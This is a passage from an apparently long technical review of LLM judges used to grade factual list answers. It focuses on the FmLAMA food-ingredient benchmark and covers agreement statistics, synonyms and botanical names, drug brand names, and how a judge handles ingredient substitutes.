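The score for a list is an F1 that counts whole items instead of tokens.

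To validate the judge, human graders marked 3,313 items from 571 lists that three models had written. The judge agreed with the human graders on 92.8% of the items, with a kappa of 0.793. A simple rule that accepted any pair with enough shared words agreed with them on 89.3%, with a kappa of 0.735. The judge did only modestly better than this rule, probably because most items are names, dates or titles, which people seldom paraphrase.

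The correlation between human and judge scores for whole lists was much higher, at 0.965, even though it was calculated from the same verdicts. One reason is that false acceptances and false rejections within a list can cancel out, as they can in a dish's score.

The correlation is also high because some lists are far better than others. Suppose the human scores have a standard deviation of s, and the judge's score for a list equals the human score plus an unrelated error with a standard deviation of e. The correlation is then

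r = s ÷ √(s² + e²)

If r is 0.965, e is about 0.27 times s, so the judge's typical error could be more than a quarter as large as the typical difference between lists.

Kappa is lower than raw agreement partly because it corrects for chance agreement, which is high here. Most of the answers were wrong, so two graders who both rejected most answers would often agree even without looking closely. The published figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.65, which gives a kappa of (0.928 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or 0.79. Kappa is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a model holds a particular fact.

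Food was one of the benchmark's eight topics. On 73 food lists with 462 items, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.954 with people's scores, and averaged 0.322 compared with 0.348 from people. The judge was also slightly stricter than people on the answers of all three models, by 1.4 to 2.8 points out of 100. GPT-4o also tended to be stricter than people in FmLAMA.

These food lists are still easier to grade than ingredients. The question writers used Wikipedia tables, left out subjective questions and added dates where an answer might change. A second person then checked every question. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran audited 481 of the finished questions and found errors in only 8. When references are that complete, a judge can reasonably reject any answer that doesn't match. The same method would reject "chili" as an ingredient of Kung Pao chicken, because the label omits it. The kappa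 of 0.793 therefore gives some indication of how well a judge might recognise FmLAMA's direct matches, but not of how well it would spot traditional ingredients missing from the labels.

A smaller study found that agreement on lists depends a good deal on the judge. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) used 80 pairs of items from QAMPARI, a dataset whose questions have 13 answers on average. Each pair had one item from the reference and one from a model's answer, both with some supporting text, and graders decided whether the model's item covered the reference item. People agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.83. Compared with the majority human verdict, Llama-3.3 70B reached 0.87, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.75 and Qwen-2.5 32B 0.72. Llama's higher kappa does not show that it grades better than a person, because a majority vote is steadier than one person's verdict and so easier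 to agree with, and with only 80 pairs, a gap of 0.04 could easily be chance.

Agreement also depends on how much the judge has to grade at once. Ardestani and colleagues gave Gemini-1.5-Flash a single prompt with all the reference items and all the model's items for a QAMPARI question. Only 36% of the matches it accepted were right according to Llama-3.3 70B, the judge that had agreed best with people. When a program first picked out likely matches and Gemini checked only those, the figure rose to 78%. A common error with the long prompt was matching a reference item to itself instead of to an item in the answer. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran also found that a judge's grades agreed poorly with human grades when it graded a whole list at once. FmLAMA's prompt also contains all the predictions for a dish, but most of its labels have only one or two ingredients, so this is probably a problem for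 only a few dishes.

### Answers that are partly right

Many of the remaining disagreements are over answers that are incomplete rather than false. One TriviaQA question asks for the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey, and the reference answer is "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward VI, Mary I and Elizabeth I". Thakur and colleagues treat "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" as wrong because it gives only part of the answer. In a sample of 900 answers from a small Llama model, GPT-4 Turbo correctly rejected 98.3% of those that named a wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of the incomplete ones. Llama-3 70B rejected 96.6% and 23.3%, respectively.

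On QAMPARI, the human graders were usually more lenient than the LLM judges. For example, one answer described where the town of Pittston is but left out Luzerne County, which the reference mentioned. The human graders accepted it and the LLM judges rejected it. Whether LLM judges are more or less lenient than people on partial answers depends on how much detail the instructions require and how strictly each grader applies them.

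Chandak and colleagues required a response to contain at least as much information as the reference. It could be more specific or add other possible answers, and a number could be off by less than 1%. The human graders followed much the same standard. They accepted a response only if it covered everything in the reference, and they marked a question as doubtful when they were unsure what format or level of detail it required. Sharing this standard probably helped people and LLM judges agree, although the study did not test how far agreement would fall without the rule. One weakness of the rule is that a model offering several guesses might pass because one of them is right. The researchers did not test how often a judge would accept such a response.

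Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues chose a different solution in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), a study of which Wikipedia facts 13 models can recall. Their judge can label an answer "partially" correct if it is right but at a different level of detail, and "other" if it can't be assessed. They exclude both groups from the accuracy score. Fewer than 5% of responses fell into these groups, and they found that the extra label made the judge's verdicts more stable. FmLAMA also separates doubtful cases, using the label "Maybe", but counts them as failures in its score.

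Longer instructions do not always help, and a rule for partial answers is useful only if the judge is good enough to apply it. Thakur and colleagues compared four prompts of 45 to 301 tokens. As the guidance grew, the best judges agreed with people only slightly more, and most of the others agreed less, perhaps because they couldn't follow so many instructions at once.

### Tasks without a clear standard

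Agreement becomes unpredictable when graders have no reference answer and must judge a quality. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with human annotators on 20 datasets, most of which do not test factual knowledge. GPT-4o, FmLAMA's judge, had an average kappa of only 0.28 on tasks where graders chose between categories. Its scores ranged from 0.84 on whether a response follows an instruction to −0.24 on a conversation-safety dataset, where it agreed with people less than chance would predict.

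Some of this reflects disagreement among people. On that safety dataset, individual annotators had a kappa of only 0.27 with the combined human verdict, so there was little consensus for a judge to match. On QAGS, which asks whether a summary is consistent with its source text, individual annotators had a kappa of 0.74 and GPT-4o had 0.72. This task resembles answer matching because the grader can check the summary against a text.

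But human agreement is only a rough guide to how well an LLM judge will perform. On a dataset about strategies of reasoning, annotators agreed perfectly with the combined verdict, while GPT-4o's kappa was 0.42. Graders differed when they scored generated recipes on several qualities, yet GPT-4o's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.78 with the combined human scores, compared with 0.65 for individual people. The average human kappa of 0.57 on FmLAMA suggests that GPT-4o's verdicts would often differ from any one person's, but it isn't enough to estimate how often.

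### When two judges agree with each other

Researchers sometimes check a judge against a second judge, which is cheaper than hiring people. Calderon and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5 grade the same 4,160 responses, and the two models gave the same label to 98.2% of them. They differed on about 75 responses, mostly where Gemini chose "partially" or "other" and GPT-5 gave a definite verdict. In one case that went the other way, the reference was "Kasur District" and the answer was "Kasur", which Gemini marked correct and GPT-5 marked partially correct.

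The two judges' 98.2% agreement is good evidence that switching from one to the other would hardly change the study's results. It does not show that either judge agrees with people, because the comparison included no human verdicts. Both models used the same references and probably learned from much of the same text, so they may make the same mistakes. If people would reject one in ten of the answers and both judges passed all of those, the judges could still agree with each other 98.2% of the time, but neither could agree with people more than 90% of the time. The 98.2% figure means only that their rates of agreement with people differ by at most 1.8 points.

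Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran regraded one model's answers to all 9,045 questions in the list benchmark with three smaller Qwen judges, the smallest with 4 billion parameters. Each judge's list scores differed from those of GPT-OSS-120B by no more than 0.024 on average. This strongly supports using a cheaper judge, but it doesn't directly show that the smaller judges grade like people, because only GPT-OSS-120B was compared with human marks, on 3,313 items.

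Agreement between LLM judges can also understate how reliable their combined verdict is. On the 80 QAMPARI pairs, the three judges had a kappa of only 0.72 with each other, but their majority verdict had a kappa of 0.87 with the human majority. Their mistakes differed enough for a vote to remove many of them.

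## When does a judge count synonyms, translations and botanical names as the same answer?

When Zhou and colleagues reviewed GPT-4o's verdicts in the food study, they noticed that it had accepted "cooked rice" and "gohan", a Japanese word for it, as the same ingredient. It had also matched "cauliflower" with the plant's botanical name, *Brassica oleracea* var. *botrytis*. A judge can recognise such pairs only if it has learned both names, and language models have learned some kinds of name far better than others.

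### The right verdict with the wrong reason

GPT-4o gave "direct match" as its reason for accepting both pairs. Its instructions allow that reason only for an ingredient "explicitly listed" in the Wikidata label, so "cooked rice" doesn't qualify if the label is "gohan".

Accepting another name for the same ingredient still serves the purpose of the probe, which is to test whether a model can identify what goes into a dish. A model that puts "cooked rice" first for a Japanese rice dish has identified the ingredient, whichever word a Wikidata volunteer typed. Zhou and colleagues list the variety of names among the difficulties of grading ingredients, and note that Chinese has more than one word for salt. The two names for rice would be different answers only in a study of vocabulary, such as one that tests whether a model can produce the Japanese word.

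The wrong reason does not change a dish's score, since MES gives one point for any of the three grounds. GPT-4o could have followed the rules and still accepted "cooked rice" as a substitute, because it can replace gohan in a recipe. But the reason matters when measuring how much of the grading depended on the judge's own knowledge. GPT-4o's direct matches include both answers that a string rule could have accepted and answers that required some knowledge of Japanese or botany. A short program can separate them by checking whether each "direct match" appears in the reference label. The same check would expose a judge that reports a match where there is none.

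The instructions may have added to the confusion. In their one worked example, the sample output accepts "ground beef" as a substitute, even though the reference label for spaghetti Bolognese includes "ground beef". A clearer prompt would include a separate reason for accepting synonyms, such as "same ingredient under another name".

Accepting synonyms can also count one ingredient twice. FmLAMA takes all its candidates from labels in the dataset, so the list that a model ranks must include both "cooked rice" and "gohan". Suppose a dish has two listed ingredients, gohan and egg, and the model's top two predictions are "gohan" and "cooked rice". A judge that accepts both gives the dish 2 ÷ 2 = 1, although the model has named only one of the ingredients. The MES formula doesn't remove the duplicate. Pairing predictions with listed items one to one, as Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran did for lists,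 would lower the score to 0.5.

Zhou and colleagues give the two pairs as examples and do not count how many verdicts involved synonyms, so the effect on the scores is unknown. They also do not report how the human evaluators graded these pairs. Evaluators who knew Japanese food would almost certainly recognise "gohan". Fewer people can read botanical Latin, and the evaluators worked quickly, so GPT-4o may have graded those labels better than they did.

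### Names that only partly overlap

A judge can safely treat some everyday names as equal, such as "aubergine" and "eggplant", the British and American words for the same vegetable. Whether other pairs match depends on who is speaking. In British English, "coriander" means both the leaves and the seeds of the plant, while Americans usually call the leaves "cilantro" and keep "coriander" for the seeds. A judge that always treats the two words as equal would be right about the leaves in a British recipe but wrong about an American recipe for a spice mix. "Shrimp" and "prawn" also overlap differently from one country to another, and Wikidata covers both with the single label "shrimp or prawn".

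Translations often cover more or less than the original. The Japanese word "gohan" means both cooked rice and a meal, so "cooked rice" is a good match in a list of ingredients but a bad one in a sentence about calling the family to dinner. A judge therefore needs to see the question as well as the two names. English "rice" is a broader term than "gohan", not a translation of it, because it also covers uncooked rice, which is "kome" in Japanese.

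Wikidata's labels do not always mean the same thing in different languages. The English entry for beef bourguignon lists "broth", while the Korean entry lists 맑은국, a clear soup. The Hebrew entry for Cobb salad lists chicken under a name for the live domestic fowl. If a researcher used these labels as translations of each other, a judge might reject a correct answer because of a poor label.

Scientific names can be more precise, but only if the judge reads every part of them. The species *Brassica oleracea* includes cabbage, kale, broccoli and cauliflower. Adding "var. *botrytis*" ("var." is short for "variety") narrows the name to cauliflower. A judge that ignored this ending could accept cabbage as cauliflower.

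One species may also have several scientific names. Biologists accept one and treat the others, many of them older, as synonyms. For example, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, note that the cougar is *Puma concolor* but also appears as *Felis concolor*. Their grading program accepts either name, using synonyms from the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), an international database of species.

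String rules are especially poor at recognizing botanical synonyms. Botanists have renamed rosemary from *Rosmarinus officinalis* to *Salvia rosmarinus*. If the reference is *Salvia rosmarinus*, the older name shares one of its two words and gets a token F1 of 2 × 1 ÷ 4, or 0.5. *Salvia officinalis*, which is sage, also shares one word and gets 0.5. A judge has to know the plants to tell the synonym from the wrong answer.

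Comparing meanings with a trained model instead of counting words does not fully solve the problem. BioCLIP-2, a specialist model that matches pictures of organisms to names, assigned a picture of the white pine, *Pinus strobus*, to the white pine barkminer, a moth named after the tree. Rayeed and colleagues found that telling the model to consider only plants prevents this kind of error.

### How well language models know the names of species

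How well a model knows species names varies widely between groups of organisms. *FishNet++* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-VL, an Alibaba model that handles text and images, on the names of 35,133 fish and other aquatic species, without pictures. The model had to convert a scientific name into any of the species' common names, or a common name into the one correct scientific name. It succeeded 3.6% of the time in each direction. On the same test with a well-known bird dataset, it succeeded 40.0% of the time.

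A judge has an easier task because it sees both names and only has to recognise that they belong together. A study by Rayeed and colleagues suggests how much easier this is. They showed photographs of organisms to 18 openly available models with up to 38.4 billion parameters. On average, the models were right 3.9% of the time when they had to write the common name themselves and 64.5% of the time when they could choose from four names, compared with 25% for guessing.

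So a model that fails to produce a name would not necessarily fail as a judge. The comparison is loose, though, because a judge usually has to accept or reject a single pair without seeing other options, and none of these models was among the largest.

Models may also be able to name an animal in one language but not in another. *Benchmarking Vision Language Models on German Factual Data* (2025) found that several models could identify a pictured animal by its scientific name in 50–70% of cases, but by its German name in only 18–28%. Their accuracy with English names was within 14 points of their accuracy with scientific names. Because the pictures were the same, much of the gap must come from weaker German vocabulary. PaliGemma 2 differed, identifying 26% of animals by their English names, 16% by their German names and 1% by their scientific names. A judge with similar gaps would grade the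 same knowledge differently depending on the language of the label.

The closest test to a judge's work uses historical texts. Between 1824 and 1886, the government of Württemberg, a kingdom in southern Germany, published descriptions of its districts and their animals. The fire salamander appears in them as "Erdmolch", "gefleckter Salamander" and *Salamandra maculosa*. Teich, Escobari and Rehbein (2026), in *Utilizing large language models to construct a dataset of Württemberg's 19th-century fauna*, tried to link such names to the right GBIF entries. Their program first looked up each name in a local copy of GBIF. If it found nothing, a language model used the old names and the surrounding text to suggest a modern scientific name.

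An expert tried to work out the answers to 300 cases and could not settle 27 with certainty. On the rest, lookup alone found an entry for 61% of the names, and 92% of those entries were correct. Adding a language model produced an answer every time, but overall accuracy was lower, at 83.0% with Llama 3.1, 80.7% with GPT-4o and 77.0% with Gemma 2.

These totals hide how the language models did on the names that lookup had missed. If lookup finds a share c of the names with accuracy a, and the model handles the rest with accuracy b, then

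overall accuracy = c × a + (1 − c) × b

If 60.9% of the names were in the database and the model got 92% of those right, an overall accuracy of 83% means it got about 69% of the remaining names right. For GPT-4o, that figure is about 63%. The models were wrong on roughly a third of the names that were not in the database. Those were the hardest cases, so a judge should do better on the ordinary names in a food dataset.

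Many of the errors were confusions between related species. For example, the program linked "Saatgans", the bean goose, to the greylag goose. With Llama 3.1, it got the order right in 98.1% of cases, the family in 92.5% and the genus in 88.9%. Accuracy was about 87% for birds and 88% for mammals, but only 48% for the 23 insects. A judge with the same weakness would rarely confuse distantly related species, but it might accept one goose for another, which is a false acceptance if the question tests which species a model knows.

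Results are better with modern names. *Overlooked sources of inspiration in biomimetic research* used a GPT model to classify organisms from kingdom to species. One of the researchers checked 100 entries against databases and found an average accuracy of 0.951. That average includes the higher ranks, which models seldom get wrong, so accuracy for species alone may be lower.

One mistake particularly relevant to judges is merging two real species. *Exploring a Large Language Model for Transforming Taxonomic Data into OWL* (2025) asked ChatGPT to check the spelling of 74 plant names. Without being asked about synonyms, ChatGPT also reported that *Euterpe edulis* was a synonym of *Euterpe oleracea*. Both are accepted species of palm, and *E. oleracea* is the source of açaí berries. A judge that made the same error would accept one species' name when the correct answer was the other.

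The other mistake is to treat an invented name as real. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models 200 made-up names of microbes and allowed them to reply "NA" for an unknown species. Across all the models, 33.6% of replies treated the name as real. The rate was 0.5% for GPT-5-nano and 92% for the small model Llama 3.2 3B. FmLAMA avoids this problem by using a closed set of candidates. A model that answers freely can make up a convincing Latin name, and a weak judge may accept it.

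### Brand names and generic names of drugs

Drugs show how much the choice of name in the reference can affect a result. A drug has one generic name, for its active ingredient, and often one or more brand names. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined the mental health advice that language models gave clinicians, caregivers and patients. One analysis counted the answers that used a drug's generic name, its brand name or both. The table gives the results for lisdexamfetamine (brand name Vyvanse), which treats attention deficit disorder.

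| Who asks | Answers naming the drug | Only "lisdexamfetamine" | Only "Vyvanse" | Both names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 832 | 33% | 8% | 59% |
| Caregiver | 480 | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| Patient | 406 | 15% | 33% | 52% |

A program that searches each answer for the word "lisdexamfetamine" misses 8% of the answers to clinicians that name the drug and 33% of those to patients, so a researcher could easily underestimate how often models recommend the drug to patients. If the program searches for the brand name "Vyvanse" instead, it misses 33% of the answers to clinicians and 15% of those to patients, so it undercounts recommendations to clinicians more. For the antidepressant sertraline, searching for the generic name alone would catch more than 99% of the answers, while searching for the brand name, Zoloft, would catch only 24%.

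A judge that recognizes both names would remove this bias, and most current models probably do for drugs this common. But *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025) reports that Gallifant and colleagues (2024) found that brand names can confuse models when they differ from the names used in medical literature. The paper itself studies Chinese medicines and finds that models rely too heavily on a product's name when identifying its ingredients. Food names can also mislead. Bombay duck is a fish, and a judge that took the name literally could accept "duck" as a missing ingredient.

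### Answers and references in different languages

There seems to be no published test of how well judges grade an answer in one language against a reference in another. The gohan case comes close, but "gohan" is a Japanese word written in the Latin alphabet and listed in Wikidata as an English label, so the case doesn't show how GPT-4o would grade an answer written as ご飯. FmLAMA's mixed-language prompts don't test this either, because they change the language of the dish's name but keep the predicted ingredient in the language of the prompt.

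Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, compared a model judge with human graders in English, German and Hindi, although on a different task. They had a language model write short biographies, then used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to split each one into separate claims and label each claim correct, incorrect or uncertain. To check these labels, two people with web access graded the claims from eight biographies in each language. The table gives percentage agreement, with Cohen's kappa in brackets.

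| Language | Judge and people | The two people | Number of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 76% (0.53) | 88% (0.73) | 109 |
| German | 86% (0.72) | 89% (0.76) | 71 |
| Hindi | 83% (0.63) | 100% (1.00) | 71 |

The judge agreed with people least in English, where one would expect it to do best, but this difference is probably due to chance. With so few claims, each figure for the judge has a margin of error of at least eight points either way, and the margins overlap. Claims from the same biography also tend to be right or wrong together, which makes the true uncertainty larger.

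Both human graders were also the study's authors, and neither read German or Hindi, so they graded English translations made by another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If a translation changed a name or a date, the judge and the human graders were grading different claims. Srey and colleagues fairly describe the check as small-scale evidence. It tested whether a judge can tell that a claim is true, not whether it can match names across languages.

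Checking that a model has the right species does not show that its translation is right. The program behind *A cross-domain tropical species dataset with Chinese vernacular names* (2026) accepts a model's Chinese name for a species only if the English name the model gives matches an authoritative list. This confirms which species the model means, but the Chinese name may still be wrong or one that nobody uses. The paper describes the accuracy of the Chinese names as the main open question. A judge that used such names as its reference would carry over any bad translations.

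### Lists of accepted names

The most direct remedy is to list every acceptable name in the reference label. *RxScribe Bench* (2026), which tests how well models read Indian prescriptions, lists the ingredients of each medicine and the other names that graders should accept for each ingredient. The dataset's creators have therefore already decided which names are equivalent. The grading program returns the same verdict every time, and anyone who disagrees can point to the entry.

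Writing such lists by hand takes expert time, so researchers often assemble them from databases. *MIRAGE* (2025), a benchmark built from conversations with agricultural experts, collects scientific and common names for each organism from GBIF and five other sources, including iNaturalist and Wikipedia. Its queries include the organism's kingdom, such as plants, to reduce the risk of collecting names for the wrong organism. If the reference is "pokeweed" and the model answers *Phytolacca americana*, that counts as correct.

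A language model can also write the list of accepted answers. Lee and colleagues proposed in 2025 to expand the reference answers by type, since people, dates and places vary in different but predictable ways. A program then compares answers with the longer list. *Knowledge-augmented Agentic AI for Mental Health Medication Information Seeking* (2026) uses a model to list the brand names of each generic drug. The prompt specifies drugs for illnesses of the nervous system, because the same brand name can belong to an unrelated drug. Making the list takes one query per reference label, however many models the researcher later tests, and a person can correct it before use. But the list can contain the model's errors, and each wrong name will cause a false acceptance every time it comes up.

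Wikidata is an easier source of alternative names for FmLAMA, which takes its labels from there. Each Wikidata item has one main name per language and can have any number of aliases, all free to download. A programmer could add these to the reference labels in an afternoon, and they would probably catch many spelling variants and some regional names.

Matching answers against Wikidata aliases might still miss the two pairs that GPT-4o recognised. "Cooked rice" and "gohan" are both main names in English, so they must belong to separate Wikidata items, as must "cauliflower" and its botanical name. One item's aliases would include the other name only if a volunteer had added it. Following links between items could match some of these pairs, but it could also match a plant with foods made from it.

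A program can handle simple spelling differences by accepting names that differ by only a letter or two. When Teich and colleagues had GPT-4o pick out animal names from the Württemberg texts, it often modernised the spelling, for instance changing "Thurmfalke" (kestrel) to "Turmfalke". Exact matching found 82.8% of the names that a person had marked. Allowing two changed letters and abbreviated scientific names raised this to 92.6%. With short words, the rule can accept a wrong answer, such as "beef" for "beet".

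### Looking names up in a taxonomic database

For plants and animals, a program can convert both the answer and the reference to the accepted scientific name and then compare them. This is usually accurate when the program finds an entry for the name. In *A Scalable Workflow for Extracting Species Interactions From Ecological Literature*, an automatic lookup linked 593 of 1,000 names to a taxonomic database, and 98.31% of the links were correct. Most of the unlinked names were non-organisms, such as genes, that GPT-4o had extracted by mistake. The Württemberg lookup also found about 60% of its names, but the missing ones were mostly real animals under old or rare names.

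Sometimes a name is not in any database. One Württemberg volume mentions the "Schaumwurm (Cercopis spumaria)", an insect now called the meadow spittlebug. Teich and colleagues found neither the German name nor the old scientific one in GBIF or any other source.

Common names need more caution than scientific ones. GBIF's online search for common names is a plain text search, so a query for "Bär", German for bear, may also return species described by the botanist Johannes Bär. Teich and colleagues avoided this by using a separate list of about 12,500 German names. Rayeed and colleagues needed English common names but found Swedish, Danish and Norwegian words in the common-name field. Without a correction, their program would have marked the right English name as wrong.

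The databases also differ over what counts as a species. World Flora Online accepts 388,342 plant species and the World Checklist of Vascular Plants accepts 407,961, according to *An Agentic Framework Using Rules and LLMs* (2026). *Integrating scanned literature and online sources to build a data text collection* notes that a name may be accepted in one database and a synonym in another, and it always gives priority to World Flora Online when they conflict. Classifications change over time as well. In 2022 GBIF changed Squamata, the group that includes lizards and snakes, from an order to a class, so Rayeed and colleagues dropped the question about order for all reptiles. A study that grades by lookup should therefore state which database it used and when.

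Taxonomic lookup would help with only some of FmLAMA's labels. It can link *Trigonella foenum-graecum* to fenugreek, but "gohan", "broth" and "tofu" are not species. A better approach is for a program to accept exact matches first, then names found in an alias list or taxonomic database, and send only the remaining answers to the judge. If the program records which step accepted each answer, a researcher can focus human checking on the judge's verdicts, where errors are most likely.

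The main reason to use lists and databases is that people can inspect them, and correcting an error once fixes every answer it affects. Saving money matters less because model calls cost so little. In the study of species interactions, running 545,967 paragraphs through GPT-4o cost about $582 at discounted rates, or roughly a tenth of a cent each. At that price, one call for each of FmLAMA's 1,549 English-language dishes would cost less than two dollars, though longer replies would add a little.

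## How does a judge handle substitutes, broader terms and narrower terms?

Some answers are close to the reference but don't mean the same thing, and a judge needs a rule for them. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o a rule for substitutes, ingredients that can replace a listed one, but not for broader terms, such as "meat" for chicken meat, or narrower ones, such as "mozzarella" for cheese. In studies of citation records and trivia questions, LLM judges were often stricter with near matches than people were.

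### Four relations that a grader can confuse

An answer can stand in at least four relations to a reference:

| Relation | Example | Works both ways? | Carries over a chain? | Depends on the dish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same thing | aubergine and eggplant | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kind of | spaghetti and pasta | No | Yes | No |
| Made from | pasta and flour | No | Yes | No |
| Can replace | one cheese and another | Not always | Not always | Yes |

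Spaghetti is a kind of pasta and pasta is a kind of food, so spaghetti is a kind of food. Similarly, pasta is made from flour and flour is made from wheat, so pasta comes from wheat. But whether one ingredient can replace another depends on the dish. Fatemi, Duval and colleagues (2023) note in *Learning to Substitute Ingredients in Recipes* that applesauce may replace oil in a cake but not for frying chicken. Kim, Venkataramanan and Sheth (2025) give eggs as a similar example in *A Survey on Food Ingredient Substitutions*. Eggs bind the other ingredients in a cake, so a vegan baker needs another binder, but tofu may replace them in a dish like scrambled eggs.

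Replacement may also work in only one direction. A baker might use applesauce instead of sugar to make a cake healthier, but would be unlikely to use sugar instead of applesauce. And even if one ingredient can replace a second, and the second can replace a third, the first may not be able to replace the third. Oil can replace applesauce in a cake that uses it to keep the crumb moist, and applesauce can replace some of the sugar in another cake. But oil can't replace sugar, because the applesauce serves a different purpose in each recipe.

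A judge can usually recognise the first three relations from general knowledge of words and food. Deciding whether one ingredient can replace another also requires knowing what the original ingredient does in the dish. GPT-4o had no recipe, so it had to infer the ingredient's role from whatever it had learned about the dish.

### What data on substitution exist

Kim and colleagues found that datasets of substitutions tied to particular recipes are rare. The main one is Recipe1MSubs, which Fatemi and colleagues built from readers' comments on recipe websites. A program looked for sentences containing "instead", "substitute", "in place of" or "replace". It kept a sentence if it named exactly two ingredients, both were close to the keyword, and only one was in the recipe. This produced about 70,500 examples, each with a recipe, an ingredient and its replacement.

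The researchers then trained a model, GISMo, to rank possible replacements. They scored it by mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 ÷ the rank it gave to a replacement that a cook had reported, and multiplied the result by 100. To test whether direction matters, they swapped the two ingredients in a random half of the training examples. The score fell from 31.25 to 30.61, which is a small drop but larger than the variation between training runs. Part of the drop may come from cooks' motives, because many replacements would also work in reverse but cooks seldom have a reason to make them. Fatemi and colleagues note that people tend to replace rare, expensive or unhealthy ingredients with common, cheaper or healthier ones.

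Adding information about the rest of the recipe raised GISMo's score only slightly, from 29.69 to about 31.3. A simple table of the most common replacements for each ingredient, which ignored the recipe, scored 27.66 on the final test, compared with 31.51 for GISMo. Many everyday substitutions are apparently conventional enough to predict without knowing the dish. A judge that relied on these conventions would often be right, but it would make mistakes on dishes where the usual replacement doesn't work.

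Recipe1MSubs can't measure how often that happens, because it has no examples of replacements that people rejected. It also has no ratings of the replacements it includes. As described, the program would keep a warning such as "don't use margarine in place of butter". The recipes come mostly from American websites, which limits their use for the other 13 countries in the food study.

*FlavourBench* (2026) reused the test examples to check three versions of Epicure, a public model that can rank ingredients by how well they match another. Exact matching linked only 3,282 of the 10,747 examples to Epicure's list of 1,790 ingredients. Among these, the reported replacement ranked above roughly 80% of the ingredients in its food group, compared with 50% by chance. It was among the top ten of all ingredients only 13% to 17% of the time, compared with 0.6% by chance. A judge that treated similar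 ingredients as interchangeable would therefore accept many that no cook had reported using. Some of those might work well, since the comments are as incomplete a reference as Wikidata's labels.

No public dataset seems to contain several people's ratings of whether one ingredient can replace another in a named dish. The evaluators Zhou and colleagues hired are therefore the only independent check on GPT-4o's verdicts on substitutes.

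### Flour in place of pasta

Zhou and colleagues report one case in which GPT-4o's reasoning about a substitute looks wrong. The dish was garganelli, the label listed pasta, and GPT-4o accepted "flour" as a substitute. A cook whose recipe calls for ready-made pasta can't use flour instead without first making the pasta, so GPT-4o appears to have mistaken an ingredient of pasta for a substitute.

GPT-4o's verdict may still be right. Garganelli are a kind of pasta made from egg dough, and the main ingredient of that dough is flour. If the question is what garganelli are made from, "flour" is a better answer than Wikidata's "pasta", and GPT-4o was right to accept it as a missing traditional ingredient. But if the entry refers to a dish of ready-made garganelli with a sauce, the cook never handles flour, and GPT-4o was wrong to accept it. The name of the dish doesn't show which is meant.

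The same reasoning would do more harm in other cases. A judge that accepts a raw material in place of the finished ingredient would accept milk for cheese, soybeans for tofu and grapes for wine. Flour matters most because Llama3, the model under test, predicted it often. Rice, wheat and flour together made up 11% of Llama3's predictions, regardless of the country. If GPT-4o accepted flour whenever a label listed pasta, bread or noodles, Llama3 would earn points just for predicting flour often.

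The country averages show no sign that this happened often. For Italy, where labels should often include pasta, GPT-4o's average was 52.4 and the human evaluators' was 55.7. Still, strictness about other ingredients could have hidden the error. Counting GPT-4o's verdicts on "flour" for each listed ingredient would show how common the error was.

### The example in GPT-4o's instructions

The worked example in GPT-4o's instructions is for spaghetti Bolognese. The reference label is spaghetti, ground beef, onion, garlic and carrot, and the predictions are spaghetti, basil, chicken, tomato and beef. The sample output has five verdicts, but beef is the only predicted ingredient that gets one.

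| Ingredient in the sample output | Among the predictions? | Verdict and reason shown | Relation to the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ground beef | No | Correct, substitutability | Listed, so a direct match |
| beef | Yes | Correct, substitutability | Broader than ground beef |
| meat | No | Maybe, "ambiguous" | Broader still |
| pasta | No | Incorrect, not part of the sauce | Broader than spaghetti |
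| turkey meat | No | Maybe, used in some variations | Can replace ground beef if minced |

"Beef", "meat" and "pasta" are all broader than a listed ingredient, yet each gets a different verdict. Accepting "beef" and doubting "meat" makes some sense, because "meat" is less informative. Rejecting "pasta" is harder to defend. The dish is spaghetti Bolognese, not Bolognese sauce, and the same reasoning would also reject "spaghetti", which the label includes.

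The written rules do not settle the verdict on turkey meat, because two of them apply and neither is given priority. Minced turkey can replace the beef, which would make it "Correct", but it is also a less common choice, which would make it "Maybe".

Language models often pick up patterns from worked examples, so this one may have led GPT-4o to label direct matches as substitutes and to reject "pasta" for a dish that contains a kind of pasta. If so, the effect could have been large for Italy. In an automated check, "pasta" made up 47% of Llama3's wrong predictions for Italian dishes, and in some of those cases the listed answer was probably spaghetti or lasagne, for which "pasta" is a broader term. The human guidelines, as printed, contain no worked example, so the example could be one source of disagreement between GPT-4o and people.

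But GPT-4o may have followed the written rules and ignored the example. Its average for Italy was 3.3 points below the human average, a smaller gap than the 4.7-point average across all countries, so it seems unlikely that GPT-4o routinely rejected pasta. Zhou and colleagues did not test the effect of the example. Running the same predictions with a corrected example, and again with none, would show how many verdicts the example changed.

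### When a wrong reason changes the score

As with synonyms, giving the wrong ground for a correct acceptance leaves the Manual Evaluation Score unchanged, but a false acceptance raises it. If a dish has l listed ingredients and its country has n dishes, each false acceptance adds

100 ÷ (l × n)

points to the country's average. For a one-ingredient dish from Italy, which has 215 dishes, that is 0.47 points. Seven such errors would add 3.3 points, as much as the whole gap between GPT-4o and people for Italy.

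A judge's wrong reasons matter when a researcher uses them. If a stricter score gave no credit for substitutes, a judge that repeated the mistake about ground beef would take a fifth of a point from spaghetti Bolognese, even though the model had named a listed ingredient. Wrong reasons also matter if the researcher removes direct matches to test the judge on harder answers. Mislabelled direct matches would stay in the sample and make the judge look better than it is.

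After a program has accepted the exact matches, the judge should label how each remaining answer relates to the listed ingredients. The labels "broader than a listed ingredient", "narrower than a listed ingredient" and "raw material of a listed ingredient" would cover the main gaps in FmLAMA's instructions. The researcher can decide later which labels earn credit, without having the answers graded again.

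### Knowledge of the dish or of plausible cooking?

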